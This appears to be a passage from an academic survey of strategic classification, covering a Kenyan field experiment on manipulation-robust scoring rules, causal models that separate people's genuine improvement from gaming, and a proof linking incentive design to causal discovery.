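People responded to the simple rules. Paying one US cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, while paying one cent per person called during working hours raised that number by only 0.5. Estimates for single behaviours were imprecise, but Björkegren and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that no payment affected the behaviour it rewarded (p < 0.001).

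Some people also found indirect ways to earn money. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them.

Björkegren and colleagues' assumption about costs implies that doubling the payment doubles the response. In the appendix, they report that responses were roughly proportional to the payment. People reacted less to penalties than to rewards, the opposite of what loss aversion would suggest. But few participants faced penalties, and someone who sends five texts a week can't cut the number by more than five.

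### Responses to hidden and disclosed rules

The standard rule for predicting income rewarded people for making calls and receiving texts, and penalised them for sending texts. The cost-based model predicts that a typical participant will change each action by the payment for that action divided by its estimated cost parameter. The table shows these predictions beside the observed changes, with standard errors in brackets.

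| Behaviour | Payment per action (US cents) | Predicted change if known | Observed change, rule disclosed | Observed change, rule hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | +1.3 | +13.7 (12.9) | −4.7 (8.3) |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −11.3 | −17.5 (11.0) | +12.5 (13.4) |
| Texts received | 0.065 | +1.8 | −6.5 (18.8) | +17.4 (22.1) |

Participants made more calls and sent fewer texts when they knew the rule, as the model predicts, and did the reverse when they didn't. But none of these changes is statistically significant, and the results for the disclosed rule are compatible with both the model's predictions and no response.

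The pattern is clearer across all the complex rules together. When participants could see the rule, 75 per cent of the estimated changes were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39 per cent when they could not. With hidden rules, 21 per cent of the estimates were statistically significant changes in the wrong direction, compared with 3.5 per cent for disclosed rules. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent in the wrong direction.

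Some of these changes may reflect the time of year, since the complex rules came later in the study than the control weeks. The difference between hidden and disclosed rules is more reliable, because the researchers assigned both in the same period.

That difference is good evidence that beliefs about a rule affect how people respond. It also counts against using noisy response for hidden rules. If people's errors had averaged zero, they would still have moved in the rewarded direction on average, but their guesses seem to have been systematically wrong.

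The participants had only a week to respond to each rule and only a few dollars to gain. People with more time and more at stake can learn a hidden rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a digital lender's decisions, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He worked out the algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

### How well the manipulation-robust rule worked

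The standard rules gave each feature the weight that best predicted the outcome when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour. The robust rules used the weights that would predict best after everyone had responded according to the cost-based model. For income, the robust rule cut the penalty for sending texts by almost three-quarters, because texts are easy to manipulate. It also replaced the total number of incoming texts with the number of texts sent or received in the evening, which was harder to change.

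Björkegren and colleagues measured error as the typical difference between what the app paid a person and what it would have paid if it had known their true characteristic. They used the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The table shows the results for all outcomes together.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule hidden, actual error | $3.78 | $3.71 |
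| Rule disclosed, error predicted by the model | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Rule disclosed, actual error | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the rules were disclosed, the robust method reduced error by 11 per cent (p = 0.021). For income alone, the improvement was not statistically significant. The overall result was similar when the researchers excluded people they had previously paid to change any behaviour in the rule, so the result doesn't depend on testing the method on the people who supplied the cost estimates.

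Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 per cent. A disclosed robust rule had an error 9 per cent higher than the hidden standard rule's. A lender that has to explain its decisions could therefore avoid more than half of the loss in accuracy by planning for people's responses.

This is better evidence for the cost-based model than the simulations described earlier, because real people were responding. But the model greatly overestimated how much their responses would increase the error of the standard rules. It predicted an increase of $4.12, from $3.66 to $7.78, while the actual increase after disclosure was $0.86. Participants may have misjudged what the rule paid, or found large changes harder than the model assumed. The limit of 1,000 shillings may also have reduced their incentive to change their behaviour further.

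The predictions for the robust rules were much closer. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding easily manipulated rules, and does not need to predict exactly how much people will manipulate them. An institution might therefore be able to choose a good rule even if its model is inaccurate about how much people will respond.

Differences between people were essential to the model. If everyone changed a feature by the same amount, the institution could subtract that amount and lose no accuracy. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate phone use found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Without the unexplained part of this variation, the model ranked the disclosed rules by their errors no better than one that assumed nobody would respond.

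The researchers treat this variation as differences in cost. But they inferred it from how much payments changed each person's behaviour, so some of it could come from people misjudging what the rule paid.

An institution could ask people to guess the costs instead of running such an experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with those measured in the experiment, but the guesses might still be useful for some purposes. In simulations with disclosed rules, the error for income was $3.88 with the standard rule, $3.64 with a robust rule based on the guesses, and $3.59 with a robust rule based on the measured costs. For intelligence, using the guesses made almost no difference.

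### Dividing ten hours between features

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people respond well to weights they can see. In September 2024, they asked 100 people online to advise a relative who was preparing a college application. An AI system would score the application, and a bar chart showed how much weight the system gave each part. Participants divided ten hours between either two or four parts, whose weights were either similar or clearly different.

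Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each hour after that by 1. With two equally weighted parts, the best answer was to spend no more than six hours on either. When the résumé counted for much more than the cover letter, it was best to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the letter.

The table shows how many participants found a best answer. The last column gives the success rate expected from random choice, which is the share of all possible answers in whole hours that were best.

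| Task | Participants | Gave a best answer | Success rate | Rate from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 | 78% | 27% |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 | 56% | 24% |
| Two parts, different weights | 24 | 5 | 21% | 9% |
| Four parts, different weights | 24 | 1 | 4% | 1% |

Of the 100 participants, 59 failed to give a best answer to a problem with known weights and costs, which is strong evidence against assuming that people calculate an exact best response from a truthful explanation.

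It is less clear how much of the fall in performance came from misreading the weights. The tasks with similar weights had many more correct answers. People could also get those tasks right by dividing their time evenly, which requires no understanding of the chart and gives the wrong answer when the weights are very different.

In the task with two different weights, participants spent an average of 5.9 hours on the résumé instead of eight. Misperception could explain this. After the first four hours, another hour on the résumé adds 2.5 points, while an hour on the untouched cover letter adds 5. Spending eight hours on the résumé is therefore best only if the résumé counts more than twice as much as the letter. Someone who knew the résumé counted more, but thought it counted less than twice as much, would spend six hours on the résumé and four on the letter.

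Ebrahimi and colleagues find that most answers in the tasks with different weights fit this kind of misperception, which they describe with the Prelec function. But an average of six hours could also arise if many people divided their time about evenly and a few spent all of it on the résumé. Three participants did put all ten hours into one part. They may have overestimated its weight or ignored that each extra hour eventually achieved less.

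Misperception alone is a less convincing explanation for the hardest task. The best answer was to spend eight hours on the interview and divide the other two between the résumé and cover letter, but participants averaged only 3.9 hours on the interview. Eighteen of the 24 spent time on a LinkedIn profile, which had the lowest weight. Misperception would explain this only if they believed the profile counted for at least as much as the résumé or the letter, although the chart showed otherwise. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that some people may dislike leaving any part of an application unimproved.

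Participants also paid attention to starting scores, which should not have affected their answers. The résumé began at 40 points and the cover letter at 60, but an extra hour had the same effect on either. In the tasks with similar weights, the people who missed a best answer all spent too much time on the résumé. They may have wanted to fix the weaker part of the application, a motive that involves neither an error about the rule nor a difference in cost.

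These participants had less reason to be careful than those in Kenya. They earned $16 an hour, or about $1.50 for a typical survey, while the Kenyan participants earned more if they responded well. The survey participants also had no calculator to show the result of each choice. An experiment that gave some people a calculator and others only the weights could show how many of the mistakes happen because a good response is hard to work out. If most of them do, applicants could respond as if they had misread a lender's rule even when the lender had published it in full.

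## Separating improvement from gaming with a causal model

In the Kenyan experiment, sending fewer texts raised a participant's predicted income but presumably not their actual income. A response model predicts only which features people change, so it can't be used to distinguish such gaming from improvement. Miller and colleagues use a structural causal model to draw the distinction.

### A response as an intervention

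Miller and colleagues' main example is a software company that uses a classifier to screen job applicants. One of the classifier's features is how much open-source work an applicant has done, meaning contributions to software that anyone may use and modify. Applicants who learn this may do more of it. The extra work makes them more skilled if open-source work teaches people to program better, but not if skilled programmers simply tend to do more of it. Intuition is a poor guide to such questions. For example, the paper cites evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality did not make them more productive, although one might expect it to.

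Suppose an applicant with features x moves to x′ in response to a rule f. Because Miller and colleagues treat the move as an intervention on someone whose original features are known, the new outcome is a counterfactual. The improvement for people who start at x is

I(f; x) = E[Y with X := x′ | X = x] − E[Y | X = x].

The first term is their average outcome after responding, and the second is their average outcome before. Averaging I(f; x) over everyone's original features gives I(f), the improvement for the population. Miller and colleagues say that a rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise.

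In the lending example, repayment counts as 1 and default as 0. Suppose applicants can raise their scores only by paying down debt, and anyone whose final score is 60 or above repays.

| Cutoff | Cost per point | Starting scores of those who climb | I(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 50–59 | 0.10 |
| 70 | 0.1 | 60–69 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.05 | 50–69 | 0.10 |

If raising a score had no effect on repayment, I(f) would be zero in every row. In the second row, everyone who responds pays down debt, but they would all have repaid anyway. Under the definition, this rule therefore incentivises gaming, as would a rule that nobody responded to. I(f) is an average, so it can be positive for a rule that makes some people's outcomes worse.

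Miller and colleagues point out that I(f) is a treatment effect, with exposure to the rule as the treatment. Statisticians call it the effect of treatment on the treated, meaning the average difference between treated people's outcomes and the outcomes they would have had without the treatment. Everyone in the model is exposed to the rule, so the institution has no untreated group for comparison. It could create one by telling only a random sample of applicants about the rule. Otherwise it has to rely on causal assumptions.

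### Rewarding a feature that has no effect on the outcome

It may seem that an institution could avoid gaming by using only causal features. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule produces improvement although the only feature it scores is non-causal. The model has three equations, with independent standard normal noise:

X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y, Z := Y + U_Z.

X might be how much a programmer practises, Y their skill and Z their score on a coding test. Practice builds skill and skill raises the test score, but memorising test answers raises the score without adding any skill. The rule rewards each person by the amount of Z. An agent who changes X by a₁ and Z by a₂ pays

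½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²),

where the numbers C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ form a cost matrix. Suppose its rows are (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.25).

1. The agent maximises a₂ minus the cost. Setting both derivatives to zero gives a₁ − 0.5a₂ = 0 and −0.5a₁ + 1.25a₂ = 1.
2. The solution is a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 1.
3. The change in Z has no effect on Y, but the change in X raises Y by 0.5, so I(f) = 0.5.

The result depends on the off-diagonal number C₁₂, which describes how changing one feature affects the cost of changing the other.

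| C₁₂ | Change in X | Change in Z | I(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

When C₁₂ is negative, practice makes it easier to raise the test score. Raising Z by 1 costs 0.625 on its own but only 0.5 if the agent also raises X by 0.5. When C₁₂ is positive, preparing for the test makes practice harder, and the agent saves effort by practising less. The rule and the causal equations are the same in all three rows, yet the rule raises the outcome in the first and lowers it in the third.

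An institution that rewards only causal features also has to learn about costs. Suppose feedback from colleagues affects skill three times as strongly as practice does, but the company rewards only practice. If the cost matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.25), an agent raises practice by 1.25 and reduces feedback by 0.5, so skill changes by 1.25 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.25.

In the causal model, raising X also raises Z, because more practice means more skill and a higher test score. The payoff formula in the example leaves this out, but agents might notice it. If they did, they could raise X by 1, let Z follow, and gain 1 at a cost of 0.5. That is at least as good for them as the response in any row of the table, and it raises the outcome by 1. The effect of a rule can therefore depend on what agents know about the causes of their own scores, as well as on whether they perceive the rule correctly.

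Penalties also affect whether agents fake or improve. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) simulates agents who can either fake one feature at a cost of 0.13 a unit or improve a causal one at 0.46, to gain acceptance worth 1. It compares two levels of enforcement, keeping the classifier, the causal structure and the costs of effort the same. If the institution audits 4 per cent of those who fake and the penalty is 1.6, the expected penalty is 0.06, and many agents near the boundary fake. If it audits 55 per cent and the penalty is 2.2, the expected penalty is 1.21, which is more than acceptance is worth, so no one fakes. Agents then improve if doing so costs them less than acceptance is worth, and the rest do neither.

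### Causal assumptions under other names

Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement requires solving a causal problem, and they argue that much earlier work assumed the solution without calling it causal. For example, they interpret functions like the "true classifier" h of Hardt and colleagues as the strongest possible causal model, in which the features fully determine the outcome.

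That interpretation does not fit the way Hardt and colleagues use h, since they judge decisions against h(x), the original label. If h described how features produce the outcome, they would have to use h(x′) instead, and children would become better students when their parents bought an attic full of books. By using h(x), they make the opposite causal assumption, that no feature affects the outcome when people change it.

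Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, do evaluate the outcome after people respond. They assume a known function that gives each person's true quality from all their features, including some that the institution can't see. An insurer, for example, may see vaccination records but not diet. They look for the rule with the largest gain, meaning average quality after people respond minus average quality before. This gain is I(f) with a known equation for the outcome and no noise.

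If true quality and the rule are both weighted sums of features, the best rule weights the visible features in proportion to their true weights. The true weights are causal, since each is the amount quality changes when a person raises that feature by one unit. The weights that best predict quality in past data may be quite different.

Even with the true weights, a yes-or-no threshold may produce little improvement. In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, quality depends equally on three features, and the institution sees only the second and third. Everyone starts at zero on the first two. Suppose the third feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 across people, and people will move at most one unit to be accepted. A rule that requires a score of 1 on the second feature gets everyone to move and raises average quality by 0.58. A threshold that weights the second and third features equally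 gets only people near the boundary to move, and raises average quality by at most 0.03.

Cost functions can also contain causal knowledge. In the work on social burden described earlier, Milli and colleagues assumed that larger increases in the likelihood of a good outcome cost more. Miller and colleagues restate this as a condition on interventions, under which a change is free if it does not raise the expected outcome, and otherwise costs more the more it raises it. Anyone who had such a cost function could identify the causal features by checking which changes cost anything. The condition also makes all gaming free, which is hard to believe, because filling an attic with books costs money even if it does not improve the outcome.

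### Rewarding effort that improves several features

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies when an institution can get people to put effort into the activities it wants, if it sees only the features that the effort produces. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort between activities, and this division is called an effort profile. The institution chooses the profile it wants and looks for a rule that makes that profile the agent's best choice.

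In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than studying does, but matching an hour of studying on both marks would take 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice. If marks rise linearly with effort and the test and homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If only the test counts, the student does better by cheating.

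If cheating and copying added 5 points an hour instead, the student could match an hour of studying by spending 24 minutes on each, with 12 minutes to spare. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then make the student study.

This comparison leads to their main result. Suppose some rule can induce a particular effort profile and never makes an agent worse off for having higher features. Then a simple weighted sum of the features can induce the same profile, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights.

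The teacher needs to know how many points an hour of each activity produces, which Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge is an important assumption. The teacher also has to know which activities are worth encouraging. That is easy for studying and cheating, but the software company in the hiring example doesn't know whether open-source work builds skill. The company can use the theorem to encourage such work, but not to find out whether it makes people better programmers.

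### Models that label the actions in advance

Some recent models give agents separate actions for gaming and improvement. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, agents can do nothing, manipulate their score without changing their qualification, or improve, which by definition makes them qualified. Improvement costs more than manipulation but tends to raise the score further.

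A simplified version shows how a stricter cutoff can help. Suppose manipulation costs 0.3 and adds 5 points, while improvement costs 0.5, adds 10 points and ensures that the applicant repays.

| Cutoff | Applicants who manipulate | Applicants who improve | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55–59 | 50–54 | 5 |
| 65 | 60–64 | 55–59 | 0 |

Applicants manipulate if five points are enough, because manipulating is easier than improving. At a cutoff of 65, only those who would have repaid anyway are close enough to pass this way. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find a similar pattern in their fuller model, where the effect of each action is partly random. A firm that anticipates responses sets stricter thresholds, which lead more unqualified people to improve.

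This works only if the lender correctly classifies each action as improvement or gaming. If the "improvement" were a course that raised credit scores without affecting repayment, applicants would behave the same way, but the five who took it to reach 65 would default.

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, also distinguish improvement from gaming, using a series of increasingly difficult tests. Both raise the score on the current test, but only improvement carries over to later ones, though some of it is lost as skills fade. If gaming takes less effort than improving, agents who care only about the next test always game. With suitably spaced tests, agents who never game can do better in the long run than agents who never improve. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*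 (2026) uses a graph of possible actions in which blue edges represent improvement and red edges represent gaming.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, try to avoid such labels because institutions often lack the knowledge to assign them. They assume instead that the relationship between features and outcomes in past data still holds after people change their features. An applicant who raises their score from 50 to 60 would then be as likely to repay as someone who started at 60. This is also a causal assumption, because it treats the whole relationship as causal instead of deciding which features are. In the earlier example with two possible causal directions, the assumption holds if the credit score causes reliability but fails if reliability causes the score.

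### False reports

In Miller and colleagues' framework, gaming means really changing a feature that doesn't affect the outcome. For example, someone who buys books without reading them does own more books. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from misreporting, where only the recorded value changes. Its main example is Medicare Advantage, a US programme that pays private insurers more for sicker patients. Insurers can get paid more by recording diagnoses that patients don't have, which has led to an estimated $50 billion in overpayments.

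A causal model can help to detect this, because a real illness has consequences that a false diagnosis doesn't. Suppose that, in reliable data, having a certain illness adds 10 days of treatment a year on average, and that this effect is the same for everyone. If patients whom an insurer records as having the illness get only 6 more days than its other patients, then 40 per cent of those diagnoses are false:

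(10 − 6) / 10 = 0.4.

Zapzalka and colleagues prove that a more general version of this formula gives the correct rate if insurers don't hide real illnesses, the analyst can adjust for confounding factors, and the illness has the same effects in both datasets. The reliable data could come from traditional Medicare, where the government pays claims directly and there is no similar reason to exaggerate.

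This method relies on the consequences of a feature, whereas I(f) depends on whether the feature causes the outcome. Miller and colleagues' framework could include false reports by treating the true and reported values as separate variables. A false report would then be an intervention on the reported value, which does not affect the outcome.

### Who decides what counts as gaming

The word "gaming" suggests people have done something wrong. Hardt and colleagues define it as using methods that are not dishonest or against the rules but give an unintended advantage, meaning one the institution didn't intend. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "good" and "bad" responses usually mean good and bad for the institution.

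Gaming can make a lender's decision more accurate. Suppose the lender sets a cutoff score of 70, and an applicant with a score of 64 opens another card account to reach it. This is gaming, but the applicant would have repaid the loan without the new account, so the gaming prevents the lender from wrongly turning away a good borrower.

People may also have goals that the institution's outcome leaves out. For *When Users Control the Algorithms* (2019), Burrell, Kahn and colleagues collected 8,875 tweets that mentioned Twitter's algorithm. Some users urged others to criticise a politician's tweet by posting a screenshot instead of retweeting it, because a retweet would lead the algorithm to show the original to more people. Using screenshots hid real engagement from the algorithm, but it also stopped criticism from increasing the tweet's reach. Burrell and colleagues argue that such attempts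 at control can be legitimate, but note that people also manipulate algorithms to organise harassment.

Legal scholars have made similar arguments. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) distinguish gaming from improvement much as Miller and colleagues do, but write that people's motives for gaming range "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble". In *The right to game AI-systems*, van den Boom argues that gaming can be a legitimate way to contest decisions about insurance, health and welfare.

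The boundary is often unclear to the people who have to respect it. In 2011, the retailer JC Penney rose in Google's search results because many irrelevant pages linked to its website, and Google punished it by lowering its ranking. The links didn't make the site more useful, so the causal definition classes them as gaming. The sociologist Malte Ziewitz discusses this case in a study of British consultants who help websites rank higher. He argues that ranking systems leave users to work out for themselves which methods are acceptable, as Kozlowska (2021) explains in *Rethinking Gaming*. Kozlowska asks whether trading links is acceptable when paying for them is not, and whether the answer is the same for a struggling small business as for a large retailer. The causal definition doesn't settle these questions, because neither practice improves a website and so both count as gaming.

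People can respond to a classifier in harmful ways without trying to game it. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child welfare tool that predicts risk partly from a family's past use of public services. Families may stop using food stamps or public housing for fear that the tool will label them high-risk. This would lower their predicted risk but might leave their children worse off.

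## The proof that incentivizing improvement requires causal discovery

A lender that knows which features cause repayment can work out whether a rule will produce improvement. Miller and colleagues prove that, for a lender without this knowledge, any method that always finds a rule that produces improvement would also be a method of causal discovery, which means working out which variables cause which.

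### The good incentives problem

In the good incentives problem, an institution knows the agents' cost function and the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, but it cannot see the structural causal model that generates this distribution. It must find a rule f with I(f) > 0, meaning that the average outcome rises once people have responded, or report that no such rule exists. Agents may respond approximately, as long as they get at least a fixed share of their best payoff. Finding the rule with the largest I(f), as Haghtalab and colleagues try to do, is harder.

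The graph of a structural causal model has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Removing the arrowheads leaves the graph's skeleton, which shows whether two variables are directly connected but not which one causes the other.

One can often recover the skeleton from data on past applicants. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) describes methods that join two variables if they stay dependent whichever other variables one holds fixed. The same tests also reveal the direction of some arrows. Suppose A and C are both joined to B but not to each other. If A and C are independent in the whole population but dependent among people with the same B, both arrows point towards B.

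The tests may not determine the direction of other arrows. Suppose a lender records how much applicants borrow, their income and their financial reliability, and each pair of variables stays dependent whether or not the third is held fixed. The skeleton is then a triangle, and its three edges can be directed in eight ways. Two of these form loops, which causal graphs of this kind do not allow. If the equations are linear and the noise is normal, the data fit the other six equally well.

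Miller and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that a solver for the good incentives problem could determine the directions of all three arrows in three calls. For any skeleton, one call per edge is enough. The theorem requires that the variables are bounded, that no two share a hidden common cause, and that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect.

### Orienting one edge

The proof turns each edge into a good incentives problem whose answer depends on which way the edge points. The steps for the edge between borrowing and income are as follows.

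1. Treat income as the outcome to raise, and every other variable as a feature.
2. Add a copy of the borrowing feature, which records each person's original amount.
3. Let people change their borrowing for free, but make any other change cost more than the highest possible reward.
4. Call the solver. If it returns a rule, the arrow points from borrowing to income. If it reports that no rule exists, the arrow points from income to borrowing.

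Suppose that borrowing raises income because people borrow to pay for training. Then a rule can raise average income, for example by accepting everyone whose borrowing is one unit above the amount in the copy. Everyone makes that change because it is free and earns the reward. Now suppose instead that income determines how much people borrow. Borrowing then cannot affect income, even indirectly through reliability, because that would create a loop in the graph. No rule can raise income in this case, so a correct solver has to report failure.

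The copy keeps the target fixed. Without it, the rule would have to require one unit more than a person's current borrowing, so the target would change whenever their borrowing changed.

The proof assumes that the copy stays the same when an agent changes their borrowing. But in the causal model the copy is an effect of borrowing, so it would change too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose changes to one feature also change the features it causes, so that someone who improves their diet also lowers their cholesterol. The mismatch seems easy to repair by letting the rule use dated records of everyone's original features.

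Miller and colleagues set the penalty for a forbidden change at 2B, where B is the largest absolute value that any variable can take. A rule's score cannot exceed B, so anyone who makes a forbidden change loses at least B. The theorem therefore needs bounded variables, which rules out the normal distribution. This restriction can be dropped if the solver uses only yes-or-no rules, worth 0 or 1 to an agent, because a penalty of 2 is then enough whatever values the variables take. With such rules, doing nothing is also never worth less than zero. The published proof relies on this too, but it can be false when scores are negative.

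Only agents who hit the target get a positive payoff, so agents who read the rule correctly but optimise only approximately make the same choice as those who optimise exactly.

Hidden common causes would produce errors in the procedure. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, suggest that education might predict loan repayment only because socioeconomic status affects both. A solver that had to raise repayment through education alone would report failure, and the procedure would wrongly infer that repayment causes education. Calling the solver again with the roles reversed would expose the error, because it would report failure that time too.

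### When changing a cause raises the average

The theorem's main condition, Assumption 4.1, concerns every arrow from a variable V to a variable W. There must be some way of resetting V that raises the average of W:

E[W with V := h(X₋W)] > E[W].

Here X₋W stands for all the variables except W, and the function h maps each person's values of those variables to a new value of V.

Miller and colleagues prove that this holds in additive noise models, where each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, if the model is also faithful. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than a numerical coincidence.

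With two variables, let Y := g(X) + U. If g were constant, X and Y would be independent, which faithfulness rules out when there is an arrow between them. So g is higher at some values of X than at others, and moving everyone to the best value raises the average of Y. In larger graphs, the best value of V may differ from person to person. Because the noise is additive, one can infer each person's noise and then calculate their best value of V.

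Peters and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful model, in which a direct and an indirect effect cancel out. Suppose each unit of borrowing lowers reliability by 0.8 directly but also raises income by 0.8, and each unit of income raises reliability by 1. Borrowing is a direct cause of reliability, but changing it has no net effect on reliability. A solver would report failure, and the procedure would reverse the arrow between them.

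The assumption can also fail without any cancelling. In Example 4.1 of Miller and colleagues, Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and has a mean of zero. X could be the stake in a fair bet and Y the winnings. A larger stake makes wins and losses larger but leaves the average at zero, so no rule can raise average winnings by changing the stake, even though the stake is a cause of the winnings. The theorem adapts easily to graphs where the assumption holds for only some edges, and the procedure then orients those edges.

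### Cost functions that contain the answer

Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for what they call outcome-monotonic costs. These are the cost functions described earlier, in which a change costs more the more it raises the expected outcome, and costs nothing if it doesn't raise it. Milli and colleagues, Braverman and Garg, and Khajehnejad and colleagues (2019) all assumed such costs in some form. Braverman and Garg used a function that maps features to true quality, while the other two papers used the probability of a good outcome given the features. Khajehnejad and colleagues explicitly assumed that this conditional probability still holds when people change their features.

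By Proposition 5.1, a method that could construct such costs from data could also be used to orient the edges of a graph, with one call per edge. The proof is simpler than the one for rules. It treats one end of the edge as the outcome and allows changes only at the other end. If the outcome is the cause, no change can raise it, so every change must be free. If the outcome is the effect, Assumption 4.1 guarantees that some change would raise it for some people, and that change must cost something.

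A single outcome-monotonic cost function can be enough to identify which features are causal and whether each effect is positive or negative. In Example 5.1, n causal features each have a linear effect on the outcome, and another m features have no effect. Identifying the causal features and the signs of their effects takes 2(n + m) queries, two for each feature: the cost of raising it by one unit and the cost of lowering it by one. The table applies this to three invented features, assuming that the cost of a change equals the resulting increase in reliability.

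| Feature | Cost of one unit more | Cost of one unit less | Effect on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt repaid | 0.8 | 0 | Positive |
| Payments missed | 0 | 0.5 | Negative |
| Card accounts | 0 | 0 | None |

The paper's definition contradicts itself when two changes lower the outcome by different amounts, because the first condition gives both a cost of zero and the second requires their costs to differ. Applying the second condition only to changes that raise the outcome removes the contradiction, and the proofs need only the first condition.

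Proposition 5.1 covers only costs that track the outcome by definition, so it does not apply to costs that researchers measure from behaviour. The researchers in Kenya estimated what it cost people to change their phone use without knowing whether making calls affects income. Their estimates don't show whether it does, because changing a habit takes effort whether or not it raises income.

### Missing information, not hard computation

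In their introduction, Miller and colleagues write that designing rules for improvement is "as hard as causal discovery", but they end by saying that their results are not hardness results. The two statements are compatible because the theorem shows that anyone who could solve the design problem could also do causal discovery, but doesn't show that causal discovery takes a long time. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, nevertheless call the theorem a hardness result, and reply that improving outcomes may not be so difficult because an institution can try out rules on people instead of relying on past data.

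In the triangle of borrowing, income and reliability, the obstacle is a lack of information. If the noise is normal, the solver receives the same data and costs for all six graphs, but the correct answers differ. No method can therefore be correct for all six, however much computing power it uses.

With the right assumption, such as linear equations with non-normal noise, the data may be enough.

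For example, suppose scores of 0, 10 and 20 are equally likely, and reliability is equally likely to be five points above or below the score. The uncertainty about reliability is then the same at every score, but the uncertainty about the score depends on reliability. Someone whose reliability is 25 must have a score of 20, while someone whose reliability is 15 could have a score of 10 or 20. Adding independent noise to a function of reliability cannot produce this pattern, so if the noise is additive, the score must be the cause.

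Curved relationships also help identify the causal direction. When the cause and the noise are both normal, the direction is ambiguous only if the relationship is a straight line. Peters and colleagues show that ambiguity is rare among additive noise models in general. Under mild conditions on the function and the noise, the distributions of the cause that leave the direction ambiguous lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all continuous distributions has infinitely many dimensions. Even in linear models with normal noise, the graph can be identified if the noise variances are equal, and *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) lists results that identify it if the variances are known or never fall along the causal order.

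These results weaken the practical force of Theorem 4.1. Miller and colleagues prove that their assumption holds for faithful additive noise models, but data alone can determine the causal directions in most of those models. An institution that knew its equations had this form could work out the graph before designing its rule. It would rarely know this, though, because the noise might not be additive or the records might omit a common cause. The methods that Mooij and colleagues tried on real data were also far from reliable.

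### One successful rule is not a solver

A lender needs to do much less than the solver in the proof, because it faces one population with one cost function and wants to raise one outcome. The proof uses a new cost function for each edge and also changes the outcome. For example, orienting the edge between borrowing and income requires a rule that raises income or borrowing, even if the lender cares only about repayment. A method that worked for every cost function, but only for repayment, would show which features can raise repayment but not how those features affect one another. We learn even less from a rule that works at applicants' actual costs.

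A single rule can also succeed by luck. In the earlier example with two possible causal directions, the lender could reward higher scores, which would raise reliability or, at worst, leave it unchanged. The theorem concerns solvers that must report failure when no rule works, so it doesn't cover this lender, who never has to. The lender would need to know the direction of causation only to predict whether the applicants' effort would raise reliability.

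With more variables, a guess can do harm. Suppose borrowing and income each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Each unit of borrowing directly lowers reliability by 0.5, each unit of income raises it by 1, and applicants can change only their borrowing.

| Effect of one more unit of borrowing on reliability | If borrowing raises income | If income raises borrowing |
|---|---|---|
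| Direct effect | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Effect through income | +0.8 | 0 |
| Total effect | +0.3 | −0.5 |

The two models produce the same data, in which people who borrow more are more reliable on average. If borrowing raises income, the lender should reward more borrowing. If income raises borrowing, that rule would make applicants less reliable, so the lender should reward less borrowing. In this case, the lender has to know the direction of causation between borrowing and income to choose a rule that works, even if it never has to report failure.

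### What "in disguise" can mean

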